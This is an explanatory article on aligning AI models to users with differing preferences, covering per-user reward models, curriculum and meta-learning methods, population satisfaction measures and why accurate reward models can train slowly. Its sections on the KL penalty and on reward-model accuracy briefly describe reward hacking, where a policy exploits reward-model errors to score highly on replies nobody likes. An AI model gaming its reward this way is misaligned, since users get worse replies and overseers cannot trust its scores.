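# Aligning AI models to users with different reward models: curriculum methods and satisfaction across the population

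## Reward models, policies and a population of users

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems do. It suits goals that people can recognise but struggle to write down, such as a helpful tone or a comfortable walking gait. Researchers first applied it mainly to control problems, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model. This recipe is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

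Alignment usually produces one reward model and one trained system for everybody, but users want different things. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about gene editing. A bioethicist wants clinical data and a detailed discussion of the risks, while a member of the general public wants a familiar comparison and a simple explanation. Both answers can be helpful, honest and harmless.

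Lambert illustrates style with a message from a user who is panicking about having to give a presentation tomorrow. Suppose three people send that message to the same chatbot. Ana wants a blunt reply that tells her to run through the slides and go to bed. Ben wants a warm one that starts by acknowledging the stress. Chloe wants the chatbot to play a sceptical audience and ask her hard questions straight away, without giving any advice. Currently, the chatbot mostly writes warm replies, sometimes writes blunt ones, and almost never plays the audience.

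### From comparisons to a reward model

People often find it easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). So a user, Ana, sees two replies to each of several messages and picks one from each pair. A developer then uses her choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour by how much she is likely to like it. A reward model fitted to one user's feedback, or conditioned on it, is called a per-user reward model.

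The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $f_u(x,y)$ for the score that user $u$'s reward model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The probability that $u$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$P_u(y \succ y' \mid x)=\frac{e^{f_u(x,y)}}{e^{f_u(x,y)}+e^{f_u(x,y')}}=\sigma\big(f_u(x,y)-f_u(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting $f_u$ to make Ana's actual choices as probable as possible. For a robot, the formula is the same, but short clips of movement replace the replies. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, score a clip by averaging $f_u$ over its time steps.

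The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score in Ana's reward model changes no prediction. A reply that scores 4 for Ana and 2 for Ben therefore does not necessarily please Ana more. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the gap between scores by a reliability number for each annotator, which is larger for people whose choices follow the scores closely. Only the product of the gap and the reliability number can be estimated from the data, so large gaps may mean that Ana cares a great deal or merely that she chooses consistently. In its basic form, this extension also assumes that all annotators share one underlying reward, so it can account for Ana choosing carelessly but not for her wanting something different from Ben.

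### Training a policy against the reward model

A policy is the trained system viewed as a rule that gives each possible action or response a probability. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability towards those that scored well. For one user, the usual objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

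The subtracted term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the policy matches the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates the person's preferences. As Liu and colleagues explain, a policy that drifts too far can exploit the reward model's mistakes and get high scores for replies that nobody likes.

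This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{f_u(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose the chatbot plays the audience once in 1,000 replies, and Chloe's reward model, quite correctly, scores that behaviour 1 and everything else 0. With $\beta=0.5$ the best policy under the objective plays the audience in 0.7% of replies. With $\beta=0.1$ it does so in 96%.

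Even a well-chosen $\beta$ determines only which policy is optimal, not how quickly training reaches it. The training algorithm learns from sampled replies, and only about one of the first thousand would score differently from the rest. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that, however accurate the reward model is, training is slow when reward variance is low, meaning that the scores vary little across the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

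### The population problem

Now let there be $N$ users. Each user $u$ has a true utility $g_u$, meaning how satisfied he or she actually is with a given behaviour. Developers do not observe $g_u$ during training. They have $f_u$, which approximates it, and they must give each user some policy $\pi_u$. Write $G_u(\pi_u)$ for the average of $g_u$ over the behaviour that $\pi_u$ produces. Kim and Choi summarise the result for the whole population in three ways:

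$$W_{\mathrm{mean}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}G_u(\pi_u),\qquad W_{\mathrm{egal}}=\min_{u}G_u(\pi_u),\qquad W_{\mathrm{Nash}}=\Big(\prod_{u=1}^{N}G_u(\pi_u)\Big)^{1/N}.$$

"Population satisfaction" refers to the mean of users' utilities unless otherwise stated. Egalitarian satisfaction is the utility of the worst-served user, and Nash satisfaction is the geometric mean of users' utilities.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have satisfaction scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The mean is 0.6, the egalitarian value is 0.1 and the Nash value is 0.42. If all three scores were 0.6, the mean would be the same, but the egalitarian and Nash values would both rise to 0.6. If instead Chloe's score fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the mean would fall only to 0.57, but the Nash value would fall to 0.19. A developer who tracks only the mean could therefore overlook a user whose satisfaction has dropped almost to zero.

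A weakness of the egalitarian value is that it depends on one person, so any error in measuring that person's utility affects it. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "egalitarian" for the mean utility of the worst-off 30% of users, which is steadier and usually higher. The egalitarian figures from the two robot papers are therefore not comparable.

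The mean and the minimum also make sense only if users' utilities share a scale, so that 0.6 for Ana means the same as 0.6 for Ben. The Nash value doesn't require a shared scale, because multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten raises it by the same factor for every candidate policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. It does still require a meaningful zero. Kim and Choi can define a common scale because their users are scripted. Each user is a small program with a preferred speed (and sometimes a preferred energy use or height) and a satisfaction score that falls from 1 towards 0 as the robot departs from those preferences. Nobody has such a scale for real people, and pairwise choices do not provide one.

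### How a user comes to be badly served

An underserved user is one whose true utility stays low under the policy they receive, whatever the cause. Chloe could be underserved for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

If everyone's comparisons go into one reward model that does not take the user's identity as an input, the model has to combine their disagreements into a single ranking, and an individual user's preferences may be lost in the average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit orders the alternatives by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each alternative by the average probability that people prefer it to the others.

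Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility each when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units each, mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 units. But the response that mentions the grant loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it lower. The comparisons record which response each person prefers, but not how much each person gains or loses. Collecting more of them would not help, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover average utility from such data in every case.

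Their language-model experiment had a similar result, although it mixed two labelling criteria rather than two groups of users. A reward model trained only on judgements of harmlessness scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 3.7% of a set of trick prompts, compared with 25.1% for a reward model trained on judgements of both harmlessness and helpfulness.

Giving Chloe her own reward model avoids averaging her preferences with other people's, but there may be too little data to learn them well. A hard-to-learn user is one whose preferences are hard to predict from the available feedback. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that one person's interactions with a system are often too few for meaningful learning. Kim and colleagues had 30 scripted users each label 50 or 100 clips of simulated walking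 and running robots as good or bad. Fitting a reward model to each user separately served the population less well than sharing reward models among similar users. The natural remedy would be more feedback from Chloe, or feedback from people like her.

That would not help if her reward model were already accurate. A hard-to-optimise user is one for whom training from the given starting policy makes little progress against their reward model, even if that model is accurate. Chloe was such a user in the arithmetic above, where only one sample in a thousand was useful. Kim and Choi found the same problem in actual training runs, again on simulated robots. Every reward model agreed with at least 90% of held-out comparisons, but conventional training left some users who wanted fast running with satisfaction close to zero. Their method, CurriPO, starts training for such a user from a policy already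 trained for someone else.

Some users have preferences that no policy can satisfy. If Chloe demands a complete rehearsal plan in five words, no amount of data or training will produce one, and the developer can only offer the closest achievable plan. Similarly, a robot cannot move at top speed on almost no energy. In their experiments with two-dimensional preferences, Kim and Choi excluded most such users by drawing preferences only from combinations they considered feasible. They judged feasibility partly by how often their data collection produced a combination, so they may have excluded some that were rare but possible.

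Telling these cases apart takes two measurements. If Chloe's policy scores well under $f_u$ and she is still unhappy, the reward model is wrong about her. If the policy scores badly under $f_u$, and $f_u$ is accurate, either training has failed or her wish is impossible to satisfy. It is unclear which until someone finds a policy that satisfies her. Developers usually compute the accuracy of $f_u$ on stored examples, and Razin and colleagues warn that such an estimate can mislead when the policy's own outputs differ substantially from those examples.

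### One policy, a few, or one for each user

The number of policies a developer is willing to run partly determines how exposed a population is to each of these failures. Kim and colleagues formalize this choice with $K$ policies, where $K\le N$, and a binary table that assigns each user to exactly one of them. The developer looks for the combination of policies and assignment that gives the highest satisfaction, by whichever summary they have chosen.

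With $K=1$, everyone shares one policy. This requires the least training and testing, and every label contributes to the policy. But Ana and Ben send the same message, and a policy that cannot tell them apart cannot reliably please both. Guan and colleagues describe the target of current general alignment as the average of individuals' preferred response distributions. A policy that matched that average exactly would send Ana warm replies at a rate about equal to the share of users who, like Ben, prefer them. Separate reward models do not remove the conflict by themselves, since someone still has to combine their scores to train one policy.

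Training a handful of policies, each for a group of similar users, lets those users pool their feedback. Kim and colleagues argue for this approach partly on regulatory grounds. The United States requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons for medical use, and repeating that work for every wearer's own policy would be a heavy burden. In their simulations, three or five policies served the scripted users better than either a single policy or fully individual ones. Those simulations used few labels per user, and Kim and colleagues accept that individual models can do better when data are plentiful. Grouping also brings back averaging on a smaller scale, so a user whose preferences nobody else shares will be placed in a group that wants something different.

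When each user has their own policy, no policy has to compromise between users. Xie and colleagues define this problem as finding, for each user, the policy with the highest expected reward for that user. They add that the policies can share most of their parameters, or be a single model that receives information about the user along with the prompt. Each policy still depends on its user's reward model being accurate and on training being able to increase the reward that model assigns.

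The number of policies does not have to equal the number of reward models. A developer can keep a pool of trained policies and give each user the one that their reward model scores highest, as CurriPO does. This works for Chloe only if some policy in the pool has learned to play the audience.

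## Learning a reward model for each user from little data

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues estimate that training one conventional reward model takes thousands of comparisons, and no single user will supply that many. PRISM is a dataset in which people from many countries judged chatbot replies. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept 1,287 of its users for experiments on personalisation, and they averaged six conversations each. Methods for learning per-user reward models therefore use everyone's comparisons to learn what users have in common, and estimate only a few numbers from each user's own answers.

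### Splitting rewards into shared factors

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version of this idea PReF. They write each user's reward model as a weighted sum of $J$ factors:

$$f_u(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

The factors $\phi_j$ are outputs of one neural network that all users share. Only the weights $w_u$ belong to the user.

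We can assume that two factors are enough for the three users who are panicking about a presentation. $\phi_1$ measures a reply's warmth, and $\phi_2$ measures how far it plays a sceptical audience. Ana's weights are $(-2,0)$, Ben's are $(2,0)$ and Chloe's are $(0,3)$. Each user's score for a reply is the sum of the two factors multiplied by that user's weights.

| Reply | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
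|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blunt | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sceptical audience | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ana picks the blunt reply over the warm one 98% of the time. Chloe picks the audience over either alternative 95% of the time and has no preference between the other two.

Suppose the factors are known and Chloe is a new user, so her weights start at $(0,0)$. After each answer, a gradient step of size 1 moves the weights by $(1-p)\,d$, where $d$ is the chosen reply's factor scores minus the rejected reply's, and $p$ is the probability that the current weights gave to her choice. She first prefers the audience reply to the warm one, so $d=(-1,1)$, $p=0.5$ and the weights become $(-0.5,\,0.5)$. The audience and blunt replies are now tied, so $p$ will be 0.5 again when she chooses between them. She prefers the audience reply, so $d=(1,1)$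 and the weights become $(0,1)$. After two answers, the weights rank the three replies in the right order for her, but they still understate how strong her preferences are.

The number of answers needed depends on which questions are asked. Comparing a warm reply with a blunt one gives $d=(\pm2,0)$, so such comparisons reveal nothing about Chloe's second weight, however many she answers. PReF avoids this by next asking about the pair of replies whose predicted preference could vary most, given what is still uncertain about the user's weights. With questions chosen this way, Shenfeld and colleagues needed 15 answers to match what took more than 40 with random questions.

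Learning the factors themselves is harder, because factors and weights multiply each other. Doubling every factor and halving every weight changes no prediction, and training from a random start can settle on poor solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues begin with a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. They get initial factors and weights from a singular value decomposition, which approximates the table by a few underlying patterns. They then adjust both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. When they dropped either the initialisation or the penalty, results varied much more between training runs.

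The table works only if several users have judged the same pairs. Most available datasets, including PRISM, lack that overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues supplemented PRISM with judgements from language models playing the users, about 50 for each prompt. Their other dataset, Attributes, consists entirely of simulated users, each with two traits, such as a preference for short replies.

PReF's evaluation also included 28 human volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of replies. Each volunteer's first 15 choices set their weights and the last 15 served as the test, but the volunteers didn't know this. In the test, they preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The factors had come from the simulated users, so at least some of what distinguishes simulated users also distinguishes real ones.

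LoRe, another method from 2025, has the same structure of shared factors and personal weights, and learns each user's weights separately.

### Latent variables and prototypes

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a second network, called an encoder, to compress a user's past comparisons into a short latent vector $z_u$. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input, so $f_u(x,y)=f(x,y,z_u)$. VPL fits no weights for a new user, so Chloe gets her own reward model as soon as the encoder has processed her comparisons. However, the reward model can only use what the encoder extracts from them, and the encoder learned what to extract from other people's data.

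PAL (short for pluralistic alignment) places users and replies in the same space and scores a reply by how close it lies to the user's ideal point. It models each user as a mixture of a limited number of prototypes learned from everyone's data, so for a new user it only has to estimate the proportions from their answers. If the prototypes were one blunt user and one warm user, no mixture would suit Chloe, because every mixture would lie between bluntness and warmth.

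Shenfeld and colleagues compared the three approaches on Attributes after 5, 10 and 20 answers from each new user. PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%; VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%; and PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61%. In the text, they describe these figures as a measure of how well each reward model predicts choices, but in the table's caption they call them win rates. VPL was as good as PReF after 5 answers but did not improve between 10 and 20.

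### Learning where to start

When a user has given only a few answers, the learned weights depend heavily on where they started. In the calculation above, Chloe's weights started at zero. Suppose instead that most users resemble Ben and the developer starts everyone at his weights, $(2,0)$. Ben then needs no questions, but Chloe's first answer moves her weights only to $(1.12,\,0.88)$, and the warm reply still scores higher than the audience.

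Meta Reward Modeling, the method of Cai and colleagues, learns that starting point. It uses the same weighted sum of factors, with just two factors in the main experiments. Training repeats a rehearsal of what will happen with new users:

1. Split each training user's comparisons into a small support set (10%) and a query set (90%).
2. Start from the shared weights $w_0$ and take one gradient step on the support set, which gives the user's own weights $w_u$.
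3. Measure the loss $L_u$ of those adapted weights on the query set. The loss is low when the reward model gives high probability to the choices the user actually made.
4. Change $w_0$ and the factors so that the query losses fall.

The training therefore judges $w_0$ by how well it works after a step of adaptation. A starting point that suits nobody exactly can win over Ben's weights if one step takes it close to everybody. Without this part of the method, average accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.8% to 63.1% for users seen in training. (Accuracy here is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen reply higher.)

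Every method scores low. On PRISM, a single Bradley–Terry model for all users reached 64.4%, compared with 64.3% for VPL, 63.0% for LoRe and 61.5% for PAL. Meta Reward Modeling reached 64.9% with the same input features as most of the other methods, and 65.3% with features from a newer general reward model. Cai and colleagues also used a dataset in which 40 annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts. With 100 comparisons from each annotator seen in training, Meta Reward Modeling scored 68.8% with the shared input features, LoRe 68.3% and the single model 67.8%.

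Personalisation looked far more valuable in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, where PReF beat a single reward model by 10 to 15 points with fewer than ten answers per user. Both the measures and the users were different, however. Simulated users with one or two strong traits disagree sharply and consistently, whereas real annotators probably agree on much of what makes a reply or a summary good. Real annotators also contradict themselves, so their preferences differ less and the data is noisier. A developer with six conversations per user shouldn't assume that any of these methods will improve much on one shared model.

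### Users whose preferences are rare

Average accuracy, like mean satisfaction, can be high even when the model does very badly for a few users. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) looked for such users by measuring how common each user's preferences are. Their measure, a user's support rate, is the average share of other users who would agree with that user's choices. If users fall into fixed types, it is the share of users of the same type.

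All the users are simulated. The first population, built on a benchmark called Personal-LLM, has 100 users, each with a different set of weights over ten existing reward models. The 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority. Every user has 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing. The second population, built on a dataset called DSP, has 500 users who each prefer one of five styles. The academic style accounts for 60% of users and the business style for 25%. Each of the other three styles, including a literary one, accounts for 5%, and these users form the minority.

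| Method | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, minority reweighted | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

P-RLHF learns a vector for each user and gives it to the reward model as input. It helps the minority a great deal, while VPL helps them no more than a single model does. On DSP, VPL's accuracy for the minority is well below the 50% expected from guessing, because the model has learned the majority's taste and applies it to the minority too. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a user with literary tastes prefers job-hunting advice written in verse, but P-RLHF scores a plain numbered list well above it.

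Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective. The Bradley–Terry loss sums over all comparisons, so common preferences contribute a larger and more consistent training signal. A personal vector or latent variable lets the model treat Chloe differently, but the loss does little to train it to do so.

Their remedy, also called PAFO, uses group labels during training and then discards them. It first trains P-RLHF on everybody, which yields a model that works well for the majority. It then continues training separate copies on each minority group, so that each group has a specialist. Finally it trains one student model, starting from a minority specialist, on a mixture of two losses:

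$$L=\lambda\,L_{\text{choices}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{specialists}}.$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second trains the student to match the preference probability that the specialist for that user's group predicts. After training, the student needs the user's vector and past choices but not a group label.

A specialist trained further on minority data reached 86.7% accuracy for the minority on Personal-LLM, but its accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5%. On DSP, majority accuracy fell to 49.4%. PAFO keeps the majority's accuracy and recovers roughly a third of the specialists' gain for the minority, which leaves room for improvement.

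PAFO's lead over simple reweighting is less certain. The Personal-LLM minority has only 300 test comparisons in total, so the difference between 73.3% and 75.0% is five comparisons. The difference on DSP comes from a larger sample, and there reweighting lowered the majority's accuracy by two points, while PAFO didn't lower it relative to P-RLHF. Both methods also require knowing which users belong to a minority. A developer can compute this from users' true weights in a simulation, but would have to estimate it for real users from the same sparse comparisons that made their preferences hard to learn.

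### Giving hard-to-learn users more weight

Meta Reward Modeling identifies hard-to-learn users from their losses instead of from group labels. If a user's query loss is still high after adaptation, the starting point and factors do not suit that user, so the next update should give that user more weight.

The simplest rule is a quantile cut. Choose a fraction $\rho$ of users to keep, find the threshold $\tau$ that separates the $\rho$ with the largest losses from the rest, and ignore everyone below it. Suppose Ana's loss is 0.3, Ben's 0.5 and Chloe's 1.2. With $\rho=0.5$ the threshold is the median, 0.5, and only Chloe's loss is above it. The update would then depend on her alone. Cai and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable and sacrifice overall accuracy, so they replace the cut with a smooth weight:

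$$\text{weight}_u=\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u-\tau}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, the value they settled on, Ana's loss gets a weight of 0.40, Ben's 0.50 and Chloe's 0.80, so Chloe's loss counts twice as much as Ana's. A much larger $\gamma$ would push all three weights towards 0.5 and remove the emphasis on Chloe.

Reweighting had a small effect on PRISM. For users seen in training, it raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 64.8%, and accuracy for the worst-served tenth from 37.5% to 37.9%. For new users, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points and accuracy for the worst-served tenth by 0.7. These differences are no larger than the typical variation between random splits of the data. The gains for hard-to-learn users did not lower average accuracy. Most of the method's advantage for the worst-served tenth came from the learned starting point. Without it, their accuracy fell by about two points.

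When Cai and colleagues focused on the hardest 10% of users in each batch instead of the hardest half, average accuracy fell and the hardest users did no better. Batch size also mattered, because the threshold depends on which users are in the batch. The main experiments used batches of two, so each update compared only two users. Raising the batch size to eight helped the worst tenth of users but lowered the average.

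The weighting rule also doesn't distinguish between different causes of a large loss. Chloe's loss is large because she wants something unusual, and giving her more weight can reduce it. Someone who answers at random will have an expected loss of at least 0.69 per comparison under any reward model, so giving that person more weight only adds noise.

The worst tenth of users were chosen after the test, so their 38% accuracy partly reflects bad luck. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and 20 test comparisons, the worst tenth would average about 46% by luck alone. Their below-chance score is therefore weaker evidence that the reward models get these users' preferences backwards.

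### When other users reveal what matters

All of these methods learn the shared factors from other people's comparisons. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies when this is possible for reward models that are weighted sums of learned factors. The learner is greedy, meaning it never tries a reply just to gain information. In each round, a user sends a prompt, the learner samples replies from a policy that favours high scores under its current reward estimate, and the user picks one. The learner then refits the factors and everyone's weights to all the choices so far.

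Kang measures success by regret. In each round, regret is the true reward of the user's best response minus the true reward of the response that the current estimate ranks first. Regret is zero whenever the estimate ranks the best response first.

The result depends on the spread of users' weight vectors, which a matrix summarises:

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} w_u w_u^{\top},\qquad v^{\top}Gv=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}(w_u\cdot v)^2.$$

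Here $v$ is an error in the learned factor scores of some response, and $v^{\top}Gv$ is the average squared change it makes to users' scores. With Ana, Ben and Chloe in the population, $G$ has 8/3 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so any error changes at least one user's score and therefore that user's choices. Without Chloe, the diagonal entries are 4 and 0. An error in the second factor then changes no one's choices, so the learner cannot correct it.

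Kang's diversity condition requires users' weights to span every direction in which an error could change the best response. Kang proves that if the condition holds, the greedy learner's total regret stays below a fixed bound however long it runs. Kang's second theorem is that if the condition fails, then for every learner in a broad class, there is at least one possible set of true rewards for which total regret over $T$ rounds grows at least as fast as a constant times $\log T$.

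Both results assume a fixed, finite set of users whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to longer lists. The set of possible reward functions must be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and contain the true one. The learner must find the exact best fit in every round. The lower bound applies only to learners that keep each response's probability within a fixed factor of its probability under the reference policy.

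The most demanding assumption, called the reward gap, is that for every user and almost every prompt, one response beats all others by at least some fixed amount. Two responses that differ only by a comma would violate it unless the developer treats them as the same response. Kang defends the assumption by arguing that people's choices between nearly equal responses are unreliable anyway.

The gap also makes it unclear how often the lower bound applies. Its proof needs two possible sets of rewards that users' choices barely distinguish but that recommend different responses. Yet Kang proves that when two sets of scores differ everywhere by less than half the gap, they recommend the same response in almost every case. Similarly, in the example without Chloe, nobody puts any weight on the second factor, so an error in it changes nobody's best response. The error would matter if Chloe joined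 later, but the theorem does not cover users who join after the population is fixed.

Kang's simulations test only the first half of the result, since every simulated population satisfied the condition. In the main experiment, ten users with ten factors made 400,000 comparisons in each of three runs. Total regret levelled off, as predicted, but the last mistake came at round 102,781 in one run and at round 379,720 in another. The later figure is about 40,000 comparisons per user, so regret can be bounded even when learning takes a lot of data. Total regret also weights users by how often they appear. If Chloe sends one message in a thousand, she adds very little to the total even if every recommendation she gets is wrong.

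## Why an accurate reward model can fail to change behaviour

Even if Chloe's reward model ranks every pair of replies as she would, she can still be a hard-to-optimise user, like the scripted users in Kim and Choi's experiments whom extra training did not help.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as the user's true utility. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $D$ over pairs of responses, it is

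$$\mathrm{acc}_x(f_u)=\Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(f_u(x,y)-f_u(x,y')\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(g_u(x,y)-g_u(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

Accuracy depends only on whether a reward model scores the better reply above the worse one, so a model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 is as accurate as one that scores them 1 and 0.

Reward variance, by contrast, depends on the gaps between scores under the current policy $\pi$:

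$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f_u(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(f_u(x,y)-f_u(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The right-hand side is half the squared difference between the scores of two replies drawn from the policy, averaged over many such pairs. The same reward model can have high variance under one policy and low variance under another.

Suppose a chatbot writes warm and blunt replies equally often and plays the sceptical audience once in 10,000 replies. Ben's reward model scores a warm reply 0.8 and a blunt one 0.2, so its scores have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of $0.3^2=0.09$. Chloe's reward model scores a warm reply 0.11, a blunt one 0.10 and a sceptical-audience one 1.0, so its scores have a variance of about 0.0001. Three quarters of that variance comes from the sceptical-audience replies, and a batch of 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of containing no such replies.

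### Why low variance slows training

The link to training speed is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each reply. The policy turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. Raising the average score by gradient ascent then changes each reply's logit at the rate

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(f_u(x,y)-\bar f_u(x)\big),$$

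where $\bar f_u(x)$ is the policy's average score. A reply's logit moves quickly only if the policy already writes that reply often and its score is far from the average. The squares of these rates add up to at most the reward variance, so the whole gradient is no longer than the variance's square root.

| Reply | Probability | Ben's score | Rate for Ben | Chloe's score | Rate for Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
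| Warm | 0.49995 | 0.8 | +0.15 | 0.11 | +0.0025 |
| Blunt | 0.49995 | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.10 | −0.0025 |
| Sceptical audience | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.00009 |

A small gradient at the start would matter little if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it cannot. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so training does not soon accelerate. Their first theorem concerns the time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by a fixed amount $\gamma$, whether one measures that reward with the reward model or with the true utility. This time is at least a constant multiple of

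$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[f_u(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

The expectation is over the training prompts, and the variance is taken under the starting policy. The constant depends on the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum reply length, the network and $\gamma$. The theorem covers any language model that picks each token by softmax, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

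The variances for Ben and Chloe differ by a factor of about 860. The cube root of 860 is 9.5, so if the constants are equal, the minimum time is 9.5 times longer for Chloe.

Chloe's actual wait can be far longer, because the theorem only rules out fast progress. If the logits in the example move at the rates in the table, updated continuously and without a KL penalty, Ben's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in about 7 units of time. After 1,300 units, Chloe's average has risen by less than 0.005. Her policy now writes warm replies 95% of the time, because she slightly prefers them to blunt ones and both are common. Although the reward model is accurate, this early stage of training has roughly halved the probability of the reply she wants. The audience's logit has barely moved, and since probabilities must add up to one, the growth of warm replies has reduced the audience's share.

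### When the less accurate reward model teaches better

A reward model's accuracy does not determine the variance of its rewards. Razin and colleagues used this to prove, for tabular policies, that any starting policy has a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true utility rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises fast.

The slow reward model gives nearly the same score to every reply that the policy is likely to write. It ranks these replies correctly, but by tiny margins, and uses the rest of its score range for replies that hardly ever occur. The fast one scores a single good reply much higher than all the others and can rank those others in reverse order. In that case, with 1,000 possible replies, it would order 999 of 499,500 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 0.2%. Training still moves the policy towards the good reply, and the time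 this takes grows at most in proportion to one over that reply's starting probability. This guarantee is therefore weak if the policy almost never writes any good reply.

Razin and colleagues show that at almost any level of accuracy, a model improves quickly with some reward models and slowly with others. Accuracy still matters, they point out, because an inaccurate reward model is more open to reward hacking, in which its score keeps rising while the true utility stalls or falls. Their result applies to short training runs, where the speed of the early gains matters most.

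The third theorem shows that the better reward model for training can depend on the starting policy, even among starting policies that are equally good on average. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to one good reply and the same low score to everything else, but the replies they reward are different. Training with either model works well when the starting policy sometimes writes the reply that model rewards, and can be arbitrarily slow when the policy almost never does.

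If the chatbot started out playing the audience in half of its replies, the variance of Chloe's reward model would rise from 0.0001 to 0.20, more than twice Ben's, with no change to the reward model itself. A developer who cannot improve an accurate reward model can therefore still make it train the chatbot more effectively by starting from a different policy.

### Experiments with language models

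To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judgement so that they could measure true utility. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The five differed in the share of training pairs that came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies by other models. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. They normalised all scores to the same scale.

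| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
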